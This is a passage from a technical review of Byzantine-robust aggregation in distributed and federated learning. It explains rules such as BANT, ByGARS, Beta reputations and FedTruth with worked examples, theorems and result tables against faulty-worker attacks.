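Xie and colleagues gave the server 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and divided the rest among ten workers. Faulty workers multiplied their gradients by −10. With four faulty workers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended training did without an attack. With eight, it was slower still but made reasonable progress and did much better than training on the server's images alone. But it rejected about half of the honest reports. Kardam, an earlier defence for asynchronous training, rejected nearly 99% of them.

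### Weighting reports by how much they help

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, proposed a rule called BANT that does not require the operator to choose how many reports to drop. They also presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Bant*. Let Δᵢ be the fall in trusted loss after a trial step with worker i's report, and let [Δᵢ]₊ be Δᵢ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The worker's weight is

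new weight = (1 − β) × old weight + β × [Δᵢ]₊ / (sum of all the [Δⱼ]₊),

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The server multiplies each report by its new weight and adds up the results, but leaves out every report that raised the trusted loss in the current round.

Suppose three workers start with weights of 1/3, β is 0.5, and their reports change the trusted loss by −0.3, −0.1 and +2. Their shares of the total fall are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so their new weights are about 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The server ignores the third report, but its sender keeps a weight of 0.17 for the next round. This smoothing protects honest workers whose noisy gradients occasionally raise the loss. Ignoring reports that raise the loss prevents a hostile worker from using weight it has already earned to push through a harmful one. If every report raises the loss, the server leaves the model unchanged in that round.

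With ten workers and 500 trusted examples, the server computes the loss on a single example 5,500 times per round. It does not need gradients, which would take more computation. On CIFAR-10, a round took about 29 seconds with BANT, compared with 18 for plain averaging, 38 for Zeno and 58 for FLTrust, whose server also has to train its own update. The number of loss evaluations grows in proportion to the number of workers, so a server with thousands of workers would probably have to test only a sample of them.

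### What BANT's theorem guarantees

The theorem for BANT assumes that the trusted loss is convex, meaning that the loss at an average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses. It also assumes that the gradient changes no faster than a rate L, and that the variance of each honest worker's gradient is at most σ². Let D be the difference between the trusted loss at the start and its minimum. If the step size γ is at most 1/(13L), then the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is in expectation at most

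4nD/(βGγT) + 6Lγσ² + 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N).

Here n is the number of workers and G is the smallest number of honest ones in any round. A small value means the model is close to a point where no small change would improve it. More rounds shrink the first term, and a smaller step size shrinks the second.

The last two terms form a floor that further training cannot remove. The constant δ₁ limits heterogeneity among honest workers. The squared difference between an honest worker's expected gradient and the overall gradient is at most δ₁ plus the product of δ₂ and the squared length of the overall gradient, where δ₂ is at most 1/12. The term ζ(N) is the error from judging reports on only N trusted examples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. More trusted data therefore reduces ζ(N) but leaves 3δ₁ unchanged.

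The theorem requires only one honest worker per round, a condition that is easy to meet because Molodtsov and colleagues count the server itself as one of the devices. With one honest worker out of ten, the first term is ten times what it would be if all were honest, but it still goes to zero as training continues. The honest worker's reports tend to lower the trusted loss, and the server uses a false report only if it lowers that loss too. Convexity ensures that the weighted combination also lowers it.

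If the loss is not convex, two steps that each reduce it can average to a point where it is higher than after either step. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover the networks in BANT's own experiments. For that case, the researchers offer a variant, AutoBANT, in which the server searches for the weights on the workers' reports that minimise the trusted loss after the combined step. AutoBANT's theorem covers non-convex losses and removes the n/G penalty, but it retains a floor of 3δ₁ + 2ζ(N) and adds an error for an imperfect search.

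They also found a mistake in the proof for Zeno. The proof treats the loss on the round's trusted sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at both the old and new parameters. The estimate is unbiased only at the old parameters, because the new ones depend on which reports the server kept, and the server used the same sample to choose them.

A simple case shows the bias. Suppose two reports both leave the true loss unchanged, but on the sample each appears to lower or raise it by 1, independently and with equal probability. If the server keeps the one that scores better on the sample, the measured loss falls by 1 with probability 3/4 and rises by 1 with probability 1/4. That is an average fall of 0.5, although the true loss doesn't change. Drawing the sample after the reports arrive makes each report independent of the sample, but the server's choice between them still depends on it.

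The objection is sound, and it also undermines Xie and colleagues' theoretical claim that one trusted example per round is enough, because a noisier sample produces a larger bias. But it does not show that Zeno fails in practice. A single example per round worked in one of their tests, where 8 of 20 workers were faulty.

### BANT's results under attack

Molodtsov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and 500 trusted images. They tested wrong labels, reversed gradients, random vectors and two subtler attacks. In inner product manipulation (IPM), faulty workers send the honest average multiplied by −0.5. In A Little Is Enough (ALIE), faulty workers shift their reports just far enough to do damage while staying within the normal spread. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the number of faulty workers in brackets. Random guessing would give 10%.

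| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels (5) | Reversed (6) | Random (5) | IPM (7) | ALIE (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 69.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Zeno | 91.0 | 15.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| BANT | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 72.5 | 85.6 |
| AutoBANT | 90.6 | 88.4 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 66.6 | 88.2 |

BANT lost about four points when nobody attacked, but withstood every attack. With five IPM attackers instead of seven, however, plain averaging with no defence reached 83.2% and BANT only 75.1%. Averaging survived because five attackers reduce the overall average to 0.25h, where h is the honest average, which still points the right way, whereas seven reverse it to −0.05h.

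The results for the rival methods are less convincing. FLTrust should give a reversed gradient a score of zero, and Cao and colleagues found that it tolerated far larger shares of attackers than this experiment included. Molodtsov and colleagues blame FLTrust's dependence on an honest majority, but its rule does not require one. Its accuracy was low even without an attack, which suggests that the training setup did not suit it. Zeno was at a disadvantage because the server dropped only three reports when between four and seven were false.

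A second experiment shows how much that choice matters. Five hospitals trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. The trusted data was 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The next table gives the geometric mean of two rates: the share of patients with the condition that the model detected and the share of patients without it that the model cleared. A perfect model would score 1.

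| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels (3 of 5) | Random (3 of 5) | IPM (4 of 5) | ALIE (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno, dropping 2 | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Zeno, dropping 3 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Zeno, dropping 4 | 0.860 | 0.735 | 0.824 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| BANT | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

Zeno matched BANT when it dropped three reports, so much of BANT's advantage in these tests comes from not having to guess the number of attackers rather than from judging reports better. Under ALIE, Zeno failed even when it dropped exactly as many reports as there were attackers, so an operator who knew the number of attackers could still have chosen the wrong number of reports to drop.

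BANT worked with as few as 100 trusted images on CIFAR-10, while AutoBANT failed with that few. With 100 workers, each holding less data, BANT learned more slowly and its accuracy occasionally dipped.

### Loss tests in open training of language models

The loss test that selected contributors for Covenant-72B is part of a system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The validator computes Zeno's score without the length penalty, on a random sample of the training data. Its trial step is shorter than a normal training step because a single contributor's report is noisier than the average of many, and a full step would often raise the loss.

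The validator could evaluate only five contributors per round. Scores for the same contributor varied widely between rounds, but the ranking within a round was more consistent, so Gauntlet builds its long-run ratings from the rankings. It averages the reports of the top 15 contributors with equal weights.

A loss test cannot detect copying, because a copy of a good report lowers the loss as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own data in every round. The validator checks whether a report lowers the loss more on that data than on a random sample, as it should if the contributor trained on the assigned data.

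After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a conventionally trained model of that size. The comparison is only approximate because contributors could process extra data to improve their ratings. Lidin and colleagues report that during the Covenant-72B run, on average, 24.4 contributors submitted reports each round and the system used 16.9 of those reports. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another open network, which splits the model itself among machines and assigns credit with its own loss-based scheme.

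These runs show that loss-based selection is practical for large models, but they were not controlled tests against attackers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour. They also acknowledge that one extremely long report could disrupt the model before the sender's rating falls, so they rescale the reports.

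## Keeping a reputation for each worker over many rounds

The basic argument for keeping a reputation for each worker is that a single round's score depends partly on luck, because workers usually compute each report from a small random sample of their data. Suppose an honest worker's scores average 1, a faulty worker's average 0.5, and both vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. In any one round, the faulty worker scores higher about 43% of the time. If the server compares their averages over 400 rounds, the faulty worker has the higher average about once in 5,000 cases.

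A faulty worker can also hide a small push within the normal variation between honest reports. If it pushes the same way in every round, the pushes add up, while honest errors tend to cancel. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a rule cannot overcome this if shuffling the workers' names in each round would leave its result unchanged. Such rules include the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The theorem applies even to some strongly convex losses, which curve upward at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. With enough workers, the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount proportional to δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of faulty workers, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the minimum curvature.

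The theorem assumes that the server has only the reports, so it does not prove that a server with trusted data needs memory. It also assumes that the same workers are faulty in every round. If the faulty set can change between rounds, as in the fault model of Chen and colleagues, the bound also applies to rules with memory.

Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum as their remedy. Each worker reports a running average of its gradients, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule. A reputation stores much less, only one number per worker. Karimireddy and colleagues list a scoring rule by Regatti and Gupta among the few methods that their bound does not cover, but they call it heuristic.

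### ByGARS++: reputations that can be negative

Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, designed two rules that learn reputations from trusted data. The cheaper one, ByGARS++, works as follows:

1. The server sends out the parameters w, and each worker i reports a gradient gi.
2. The server multiplies each report by the worker's current reputation qi, adds up the results, and subtracts the total times a step size γ from w.
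3. It computes the trusted gradient g0 at the old parameters, from a random sample of the trusted data.
4. It moves each reputation toward the inner product of the worker's report with g0:

new qi = (1 − α) × old qi + α(gi · g0).

Here α is a second step size. If α is 0.1, a worker with a reputation of 0.5 whose report has an inner product of −8 with g0 gets a new reputation of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−8) = −0.35. All reputations start at 0, so the first round leaves the model unchanged. The server can do the last two steps while the workers compute their next gradients, so no worker has to wait for them.

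Regatti and colleagues allow negative reputations because a report that consistently points the wrong way is still informative, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses it. Negative scores ruined FLTrust because it divides by their sum, but ByGARS++ does no such division. Tracking reputation over many rounds also helps with random reports. In any one round, about half of them have a positive cosine with g0 and would earn some weight from FLTrust, but over many rounds their inner products with g0 average roughly 0.

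### Where the reputations settle

Suppose that a worker's report is, on average, κ times the true gradient. An honest worker has κ = 1. A worker that reverses its gradient and doubles it has κ = −2, and one that sends random vectors with an average of zero has κ = 0. The trusted gradient equals the true gradient on average, so the expected inner product is κ times the squared length of the true gradient. If the model stood still, each reputation would settle around

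q = κ‖∇F‖²,

where ∇F is the true gradient.

With one worker of each kind, κ = (1, −2, 0). If ‖∇F‖² is 4, the reputations settle at q = (4, −8, 0). The expected aggregate is then 4 × 1 + (−8) × (−2) + 0 × 0 = 20 times the true gradient. The sign-flipping worker contributes 16 of the 20, four times as much as the honest worker. In general, each worker contributes κ²‖∇F‖² times the true gradient. This factor is never negative, so it does not matter how many workers reverse their reports.

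The reputations also affect the length of the step. When the true gradient becomes 10 times shorter, the reputations become 100 times smaller and the aggregate 1,000 times shorter. Late in training, the inner products become small and mostly random, and they could erase honest workers' reputations. Regatti and colleagues therefore reduce both step sizes over time, so that late scores have little effect.

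The convergence proof also requires the ratio γ/α to fall to zero, so that the reputations can settle near their equilibrium before the model w has changed much. The schedules in the experiments satisfied this condition only in the very long run. With t as the time index, γ shrank roughly like 1/t and α like 1/t^0.9, so t must eventually grow about a thousandfold for the ratio to halve. In the CIFAR-10 tests of ByGARS++, γ started at 0.2 and α at 0.001, so describing the reputations as settling first idealises those runs.

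### ByGARS: looking one step ahead

ByGARS, the rule that needs more computation, searches for the reputations that would most reduce the trusted loss after the combined step, much as AutoBANT later did with its weights. The server takes a trial step with the current reputations and computes the trusted gradient at the resulting point. It then takes each report's inner product with that gradient, multiplies it by αγ, and adds the result to that worker's reputation. Every trial step starts from the original w, and in most of the experiments the server took three trial steps before the real one.

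In the one-number model from the first section, suppose w is 3, the trusted measurement is 2.05, γ is 0.1 and α is 1. One worker sends 1, another sends −1, and both reputations start at 0. The first trial step therefore leaves w at 3, where the trusted gradient is 0.95, and the reputations become 0.095 and −0.095. A step with these reputations would take w to 2.981. The trusted gradient there is 0.931, so the next repetition moves the reputations to about 0.188 and −0.188. They keep moving away from 0 as long as a longer step would reduce the trusted loss.

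ByGARS does not use a factor of (1 − α) to make old evidence fade. In the tests, its reputations levelled off, often at values other than zero, whereas those of ByGARS++ grew at first and then returned toward zero. The repeated trial steps in ByGARS require the server to compute several trusted gradients per round while the workers are idle.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Regatti and colleagues proved that ByGARS++ reaches the minimum with probability 1, even if no worker is honest. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It also assumes that the parameters and reputations stay bounded.

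The assumption about faults is more restrictive. Every faulty worker must compute an honest gradient and multiply it by a random number whose distribution stays the same throughout training. At least one worker's multiplier must have a non-zero average. This covers a hardware fault that flips the sign of a gradient, but not a worker that adds a vector of its own choosing, trains on wrong labels, coordinates its reports with others or changes its behaviour after earning a reputation. The researchers acknowledge the last limitation in a later workshop version, *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2021).

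The proof also assumes that the trusted gradient is a fresh, unbiased estimate in every round. If the server keeps sampling from the same few hundred examples, averaging over rounds removes the noise from sampling within that dataset, but not the error in the dataset itself.

### Tests with eight workers

The researchers trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using eight workers and 250 trusted examples. They divided the remaining training data evenly and at random among the workers, so the honest workers had similar data. They compared both rules with the median, plain averaging, and an average of only the honest reports and the trusted gradient. That last average shows how well a rule could do by discarding every faulty report.

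When all eight workers reversed their gradients, both rules performed about as well on CIFAR-10 as they did without an attack. The average of honest reports did worse because it had only the trusted gradient to use. Both rules could still use the workers' reports because reversing a gradient destroys no information. The server only has to learn that each worker's sign is wrong, and the workers then supply as much useful data as honest ones would.

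In a harder test with a mixed attack, seven of the eight workers were faulty: three always or usually reversed their gradients, two used wrong labels, one sent random noise and one sent a constant vector. The model kept learning on CIFAR-10 under both rules, with the same settings as in the other tests. The faulty workers' reputations ended up negative or close to zero.

The server rescaled every report to a fixed length to prevent numerical overflow, but this also removes the effect of κ's size on the reputation. A worker that sends −2 times its gradient then looks the same as one that sends −1 times its gradient, and the factor of 20 in the worked example would not appear. The rules sometimes do better than averaging the honest reports, which Regatti and colleagues attribute to the effect of reputations on step length. Small differences in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of how well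 the reputations reflect the workers' reliability.

The clearest failure came under ALIE, the attack with small coordinated shifts, which Regatti and colleagues call LIE. With three attackers, ByGARS++ did well on MNIST and lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with four it failed on both. ByGARS withstood three attackers and lost some accuracy with four. On a simulated regression problem with a strongly convex loss, both rules withstood four attackers.

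Karimireddy and colleagues use this kind of attack to argue for memory, yet reputations failed against it. Regatti and colleagues leave the failure to future work, but it probably happens because the server keeps only a record of each worker's inner product with g0. Suppose g0 is (1, 0), honest reports average (1, 0) and the attackers' reports average (1, −0.5). Both kinds of report then have an average inner product of 1 with g0, so more rounds give a more precise estimate of that number without revealing any difference between the workers. Momentum keeps the whole vector, so the persistent −0.5 would stand out as the noise averaged away. In the ByGARS runs, all workers had almost equal reputations under this attack, so ByGARS was in effect averaging the reports. Plain averaging with no defence also did reasonably well against three attackers.

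### The exponential moving average

Most systems with reputations use one of two formulas, whatever test supplies the scores. An exponential moving average mixes the old reputation with the latest score:

new reputation = β × old reputation + (1 − β) × score.

With β = 0.9, a reputation of 0.8 drops to 0.72 if the worker scores 0. ByGARS++ uses this formula with β = 1 − α, and BANT uses it for its weights.

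A larger β removes more noise but makes the reputation respond more slowly when a worker's behaviour changes. If the scores are independent, β = 0.9 eventually reduces their variance as much as a plain average of 19 rounds would, and β = 0.95 as much as an average of 39. After a change in behaviour, the reputation moves halfway to its new level in about 7 rounds with β = 0.9 and about 14 with β = 0.95.

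*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with β = 0.9 and scores based on the angle and length of reports. A fifth of the workers began reversing their gradients in round 10. Their reputations fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while those of honest workers stayed above 0.85. A worker that scored 0 in every round would have needed 12 rounds to fall that far.

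The score can also come from a robust filter instead of trusted data. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) uses β = 0.95 and bases each score on whether the filter accepted the report. The reputation then estimates how often the filter accepts a worker's reports, which is useful only if the filter is usually right.

### The Beta reputation

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, developed the other formula for online marketplaces, where buyers needed to judge strangers from past transactions. It is named after the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown probability. After r successes and s failures, the reputation is

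(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a worker with seven successes and one failure has 8/10 = 0.8. The server multiplies the counts by an ageing factor before adding the latest result, so that old evidence fades.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with an ageing factor of 0.95, which it also applies to the two starting counts of 1. If the worker with counts of 8 and 2 now fails, the counts become 7.6 and 1.9 + 1 = 2.9, and its reputation falls from 0.8 to about 0.72. An exponential average with β = 0.95 would fall only to 0.76.

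The two formulas become the same in the long run. With an ageing factor of 0.95, the total count approaches 20, and each new result then counts for a twentieth of the reputation, as in an exponential average with β = 0.95. They differ mainly for newcomers. After one success, a newcomer's Beta reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while the exponential average rises only to 0.525. The server can also use the total count, which measures how much evidence it has, to distinguish a newcomer from an established worker that succeeds half the time. Jia and colleagues use this to keep newcomers out of sensitive decisions.

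Tracking reputation over many rounds makes a difference between workers easier to detect, but does not enlarge it. Jia and colleagues showed that the expected gap between the reputations of honest and faulty workers approaches the difference between the rates at which they pass the server's test. If honest workers pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 60%, a faulty worker keeps two-thirds of an honest worker's weight, however many rounds are run. To reduce that weight further, the server needs a test that faulty workers fail more often, or a rule that excludes workers whose reputation falls below some threshold.

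The system has no central server. At least three participants test whether each report improves accuracy on parts of a public set of 5,000 images, and a majority vote decides whether it counts as a success. In one deployment, a fifth of the machines were unreliable, sending wrong gradients 40% of the time. Honest machines' reputations rose above 0.85 and unreliable ones' fell below 0.40, but the two groups took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the method performed about as well as plain averaging. The unreliable machines' reputations fell further than the formula suggests. If correct reports pass about 85% of the time, a machine that is right 60% of the time should pass about 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% of the tests on its correct reports alone.

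The system reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the workers reversed their updates, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust, which keeps no reputations. Each figure came from a single run, so the gap means little, but the results give no evidence that keeping reputations improved on a good single-round score.

### Blocking workers and limiting their reports

A server can also use a reputation to remove a worker. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, start each worker with a count of three successes and three failures. A report fails if its cosine similarity to the average of the reports is too far from the typical value, so the method needs an honest majority instead of trusted data. The server weights each report by the worker's share of the data times its reputation. It blocks a worker once the probability that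 the worker's true success rate is below one half reaches about 0.95, which takes at least five failures.

In the tests, 30% of the workers were faulty. The server blocked every worker that sent large random changes, nearly always after five rounds. Workers with wrong labels sometimes took longer to block, averaging 13.7 rounds on MNIST with ten workers. On CIFAR-10, the server blocked only 20% of workers with noisy images when there were ten workers in total, and 2.7% when there were a hundred. Accuracy barely fell, so those workers may have been doing little harm. Larger starting counts would protect honest workers from a run of bad luck, but would give faulty ones more time before they were blocked.

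A low reputation limits a worker's weight but not the length of its report, and low scores have the same weakness. *FLARE* (2025), which weights updates by reputation and amount of data, therefore shortens long updates before averaging them.

### Combining memory with a distance test

Because a reputation changes slowly and a single-round test ignores earlier rounds, *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) combines them, weighting each report by its score in the current round times its sender's reputation. The score depends on the report's distance from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the workers' parameter vectors. A report within distance 3 scores 1, a report at distance 7 or more scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. The reputation is an exponential average of the worker's scores.

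A report at distance 4 scores 0.75. If its sender has a reputation of 0.8, the report's weight is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 before the server divides by the sum of the weights. A report at distance 7 gets no weight, whatever its sender's reputation, and even a report that looks normal gets little weight if its sender has a poor reputation.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the parts separately on a model that detects attacks in 5G network traffic. Ten workers with differing data trained the model, and seven of them were malicious.

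| Weight based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score and reputation | 98.66% |
| Score only | 84.77% |
| Reputation only | 78.52% |

The researchers explain that reputation alone did worst because attackers could do damage before their reputations fell. Training lasted only 20 rounds, so those early rounds made up a large part of it. Reputation might have done better in a longer run.

The combination's accuracy depended heavily on the distance thresholds. It stayed at 98.66% for several settings with an upper threshold of 6 or 7, but fell to 55.35% when the thresholds were 10 and 20. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the fall to the exclusion of honest reports, but higher thresholds accept more reports, so it is more likely that the server let malicious ones in. They also describe all the differences between the combination and other rules as statistically significant, but six of their nine p-values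 are above 0.05, including the one for FLTrust.

The success against seven malicious workers out of ten must have depended on how those workers behaved. If all seven had sent the same false parameters, the geometric median would have been equal to them. Each of the seven reports would have scored 1 in every round, and the malicious workers' reputations would have risen.

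## Taking the reference from a leader or from the participants themselves

Some researchers reject trusted data as the source of the reference. Ebron, Zhang and Yang argue in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model* that a clean dataset on the server is impractical in many applications. For example, hospitals that train a model together because they cannot pool patient records may be unable to give the server any records. The data the server can obtain may also be unrepresentative, and FLTrust performed worse when most of its trusted examples came from one class. On this view, the workers' reports are a better source because together they reflect all the data.

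The server can summarise the current reports, or the group can appoint a leader. In a network without a server, each worker can use its own parameters or those of its neighbours.

### A summary of the current reports

The simplest change to a rule like FLTrust is to replace g0 with a median or trimmed mean of the reports. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* uses a trimmed mean that leaves out the largest 20% and the smallest 20% of the values for each parameter. A report's score is its cosine similarity to this mean. The server halves the score if the report is more than 3 times or less than a tenth as long as the median report. The scores then go into the exponential average described in the previous section. When 40% of the workers reversed their updates, a model that detects network attacks stayed above 94% accuracy under this rule, compared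 with 91.2% under the median and 52.3% under plain averaging.

Two features of the design weaken this result. If the false values are 40% of the total and all lie on the same side, trimming removes only half of them, and a third of the values left in the reference are false. The framework also hides each report behind random masks that cancel only when the server adds all the reports. But the server needs the individual reports to score them, so the masking and the scoring cannot work together as described.

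Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, compare each report with the coordinate-wise median of the round's reports. The score is

((1 + c)/2) × exp(−max(0, r − 1.5)),

where c is the report's cosine similarity to the median and r is its length divided by the median length. The server rejects reports that score below 0.55. A report of normal length therefore needs a cosine of at least 0.1, and a report in exactly the right direction can be up to about 2.1 times the median length.

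A second test measures how much each report changes accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. The server rejects a report only if this change is far below the median change across reports. A report from an honest worker with unusual data can therefore pass even if it lowers accuracy. This test still needs a dataset on the server, so only part of the reference comes from the workers.

In the experiments, 50 workers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with ten taking part in each round. A fifth of the workers shifted every label by one. The last column shows a version that weighted reports by reputation but rejected none.

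| Differences between workers' data | False reports rejected | Honest reports kept | Accuracy with rejection | Accuracy with weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 95.82% | 90.30% | 98.37% | 98.41% |
| Severe | 88.55% | 76.90% | 95.25% | 96.43% |

Plain averaging reached only 72.8% and 79.6%, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. Rejection never did better than weighting, and with severe differences it lowered accuracy by more than a point because the server discarded almost a quarter of the honest reports. A simpler version with weights from the accuracy test alone did as well as the weights in the last column, so the experiments give little evidence that comparing reports with the median helped.

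Random selection adds the risk that attackers make up half or more of the workers drawn in a round, even when most workers are honest. If the server draws ten workers from 50, of whom ten are malicious, this happens in about one round in 55. The median is unreliable in those rounds.

### Voting on every parameter

*Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the median with a vote. Its method, Byzantine-FedVote, trains a model whose parameters are nearly all 1 or −1, so each worker reports a list of 1s and −1s. For each parameter, the server treats the more common value as correct. A worker's score is the share of parameters on which it agreed with the result. The server smooths the scores over rounds with β = 0.5 and uses them to weight the workers' votes.

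Every report has the same length, so the server does not need to rescale them, but the scores do not separate workers sharply. A worker that votes at random agrees with the majority about half the time, so it scores about 0.5. Since no honest worker can score more than 1, the random voter keeps at least half as much weight as any honest worker.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 31 workers whose data differed. Up to 15 of them inverted their votes, trained on wrong labels or voted at random. Accuracy fell by less than 7% under each attack, and the method withstood the attacks better than the median or Krum did. The method assumes that at least half the workers behave normally, so 15 is the most it could be expected to tolerate.

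### Finding the reference and the weights together

Ebron and colleagues' method, FedTruth, uses the weighted average itself as the reference. The weights and the average depend on each other, so the server alternates between calculating them. It starts from the plain average, gives more weight to reports closer to it, recalculates the average and repeats until the result settles, usually after 5 to 40 repetitions.

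In one version, each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the report's distance from the current average. If the reports are 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 10, the average starts at 4.75 and moves to 3.70, 3.26 and then 3.11. With Euclidean distance, this is the standard procedure for calculating the geometric median, so like the geometric median it needs an honest majority. Ebron and colleagues offer a proof that FedTruth is robust, but one step assumes that the distance from a faulty report to an honest one is no greater than the largest distance between honest reports, and a faulty worker can easily violate this assumption.

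The choice of distance measure also mattered in their tests. Euclidean distance worked against attackers who multiplied their updates by ten, while angle, which ignores length, failed. Angle did best against a backdoor that several attackers had split among themselves.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* compares the reputations that different filters produce, using a simulation in which each filter's error rates determine how often workers pass. With MultiKrum, the average reputation of malicious workers was close to zero, and that of honest workers was about 0.68 higher. With another method, AutoDFL, malicious workers kept reputations of up to about 0.85 when the workers' data differed and the backdoor was hard to notice.

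### Networks without a server

In some networks, each worker, or node, exchanges parameters directly with its neighbours and combines theirs with its own. A node can always rely on its own parameters, so its model is an obvious reference. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), each node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. This resembles Cao and Lai's filter, with the node's model in place of the trusted gradient.

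Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, also use each node's own data as its trusted data. A node discards outlying models with MultiKrum, then weights the rest by their accuracy on a sample of its training data. Their experiments tested the system on selfish nodes that withheld their models, but not on hostile ones.

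*On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (Gholami, Torkzaban and Baras, 2021) proposes two tests, either of which can supply the successes and failures for a Beta reputation. One test uses the group as the reference. A node calculates the average squared distance between a neighbour's model and all the models the node has, including its own. The neighbour passes if this average is at most a chosen multiple of the median for all neighbours.

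The other test compares a neighbour's models with the node's own. The neighbour passes if its latest model is at least as close to the node's previous model as its preceding one was. Because the test measures movement rather than position, a faulty neighbour can pass it easily. If the node's model stays at 3, a neighbour that sends 10, 9.9 and 9.8 passes every time. An honest neighbour that has already reached 3 fails whenever noise moves it slightly away.

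With 80 nodes, 10% of them sending random parameters, training with the reputation system ended with a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.14 without an attack. Without reputations, training failed to converge. Each attacker kept its random parameters within the range of values it had received from its neighbours, so they were not extreme.

### Accumulating discrepancies until a weight reaches zero

Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, study a simpler problem than training, called consensus. Each node starts with a vector, and the honest nodes must end up with the same one. Faulty nodes may send anything, including different vectors to different neighbours. In each round, every honest node i does the following:

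1. It receives a vector from each neighbour and calculates their coordinate-wise median, which is the reference.
2. For each neighbour j, it finds the entry of j's vector that differs most from the median. The size of that difference is the discrepancy lij.
3. It adds the discrepancy to a total that fades over time: new Lij = λ × old Lij + lij, where λ is between 0 and 1.
4. It gives the neighbour a weight of max(0, −ηLij − τ), where η is a positive constant and τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1.
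5. It replaces its own vector xi with (1 − α)xi + α × (the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors), where α is between 0 and 1.

The formula in step 4, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold, so a large enough total gives a weight of exactly zero. If the node instead divided positive scores by their sum, as FLTrust does, every neighbour with a positive score would keep some weight.

Suppose the neighbours send 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 2.0, with λ = 0.8 and η = 0.1. The median is 2.95, so the neighbour that sends 2.0 has a discrepancy of 0.95, while the others have at most 0.15. In the first round, that neighbour's weight is 0.185 and the others' weights are about 0.27 each. If all four keep sending the same values, the weight of the neighbour that sends 2.0 falls to about 0.01 in the sixth round and to zero in the seventh.

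The convergence theorem requires every honest node to have more honest neighbours than faulty ones, and the honest nodes to form a connected network among themselves. The length of faulty messages must be limited, and η must be small enough. The permitted value of η shrinks as messages get longer, nodes have more neighbours and memory lasts longer. Under these conditions, disagreement among the honest nodes shrinks at a steady rate until it is within a fixed bound.

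The theorem guarantees exact agreement only if every faulty message is at least 1/(ηd) away from the honest average, where d is the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest node has. If d is 3 in the example, that distance is 3.33, so the guarantee does not cover a neighbour that sends 2.0. A separate result shows that if the honest nodes do come to agree, any faulty neighbour that stays more than (1 − λ)/(ηd) away eventually gets a weight of zero. This distance is only 0.67 in the example, because the total accumulates evidence over many rounds.

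A node does not need to know how many of its neighbours are faulty, as long as fewer than half of them are. The theorem bounds only how far apart the honest nodes are, so they could still agree on a vector that faulty messages have shifted. In the experiments, though, the result stayed close to the honest nodes' initial average.

### An attack on the node's own reference

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a Wi-Fi network of ten devices, eight of them Raspberry Pi computers. Six of the ten were faulty, which the theorem allows because it limits only the faulty nodes among each honest node's neighbours. Two of the faulty devices sent random vectors. The other four sent each neighbour's latest vector back to it, adding 100 to one entry every tenth round.

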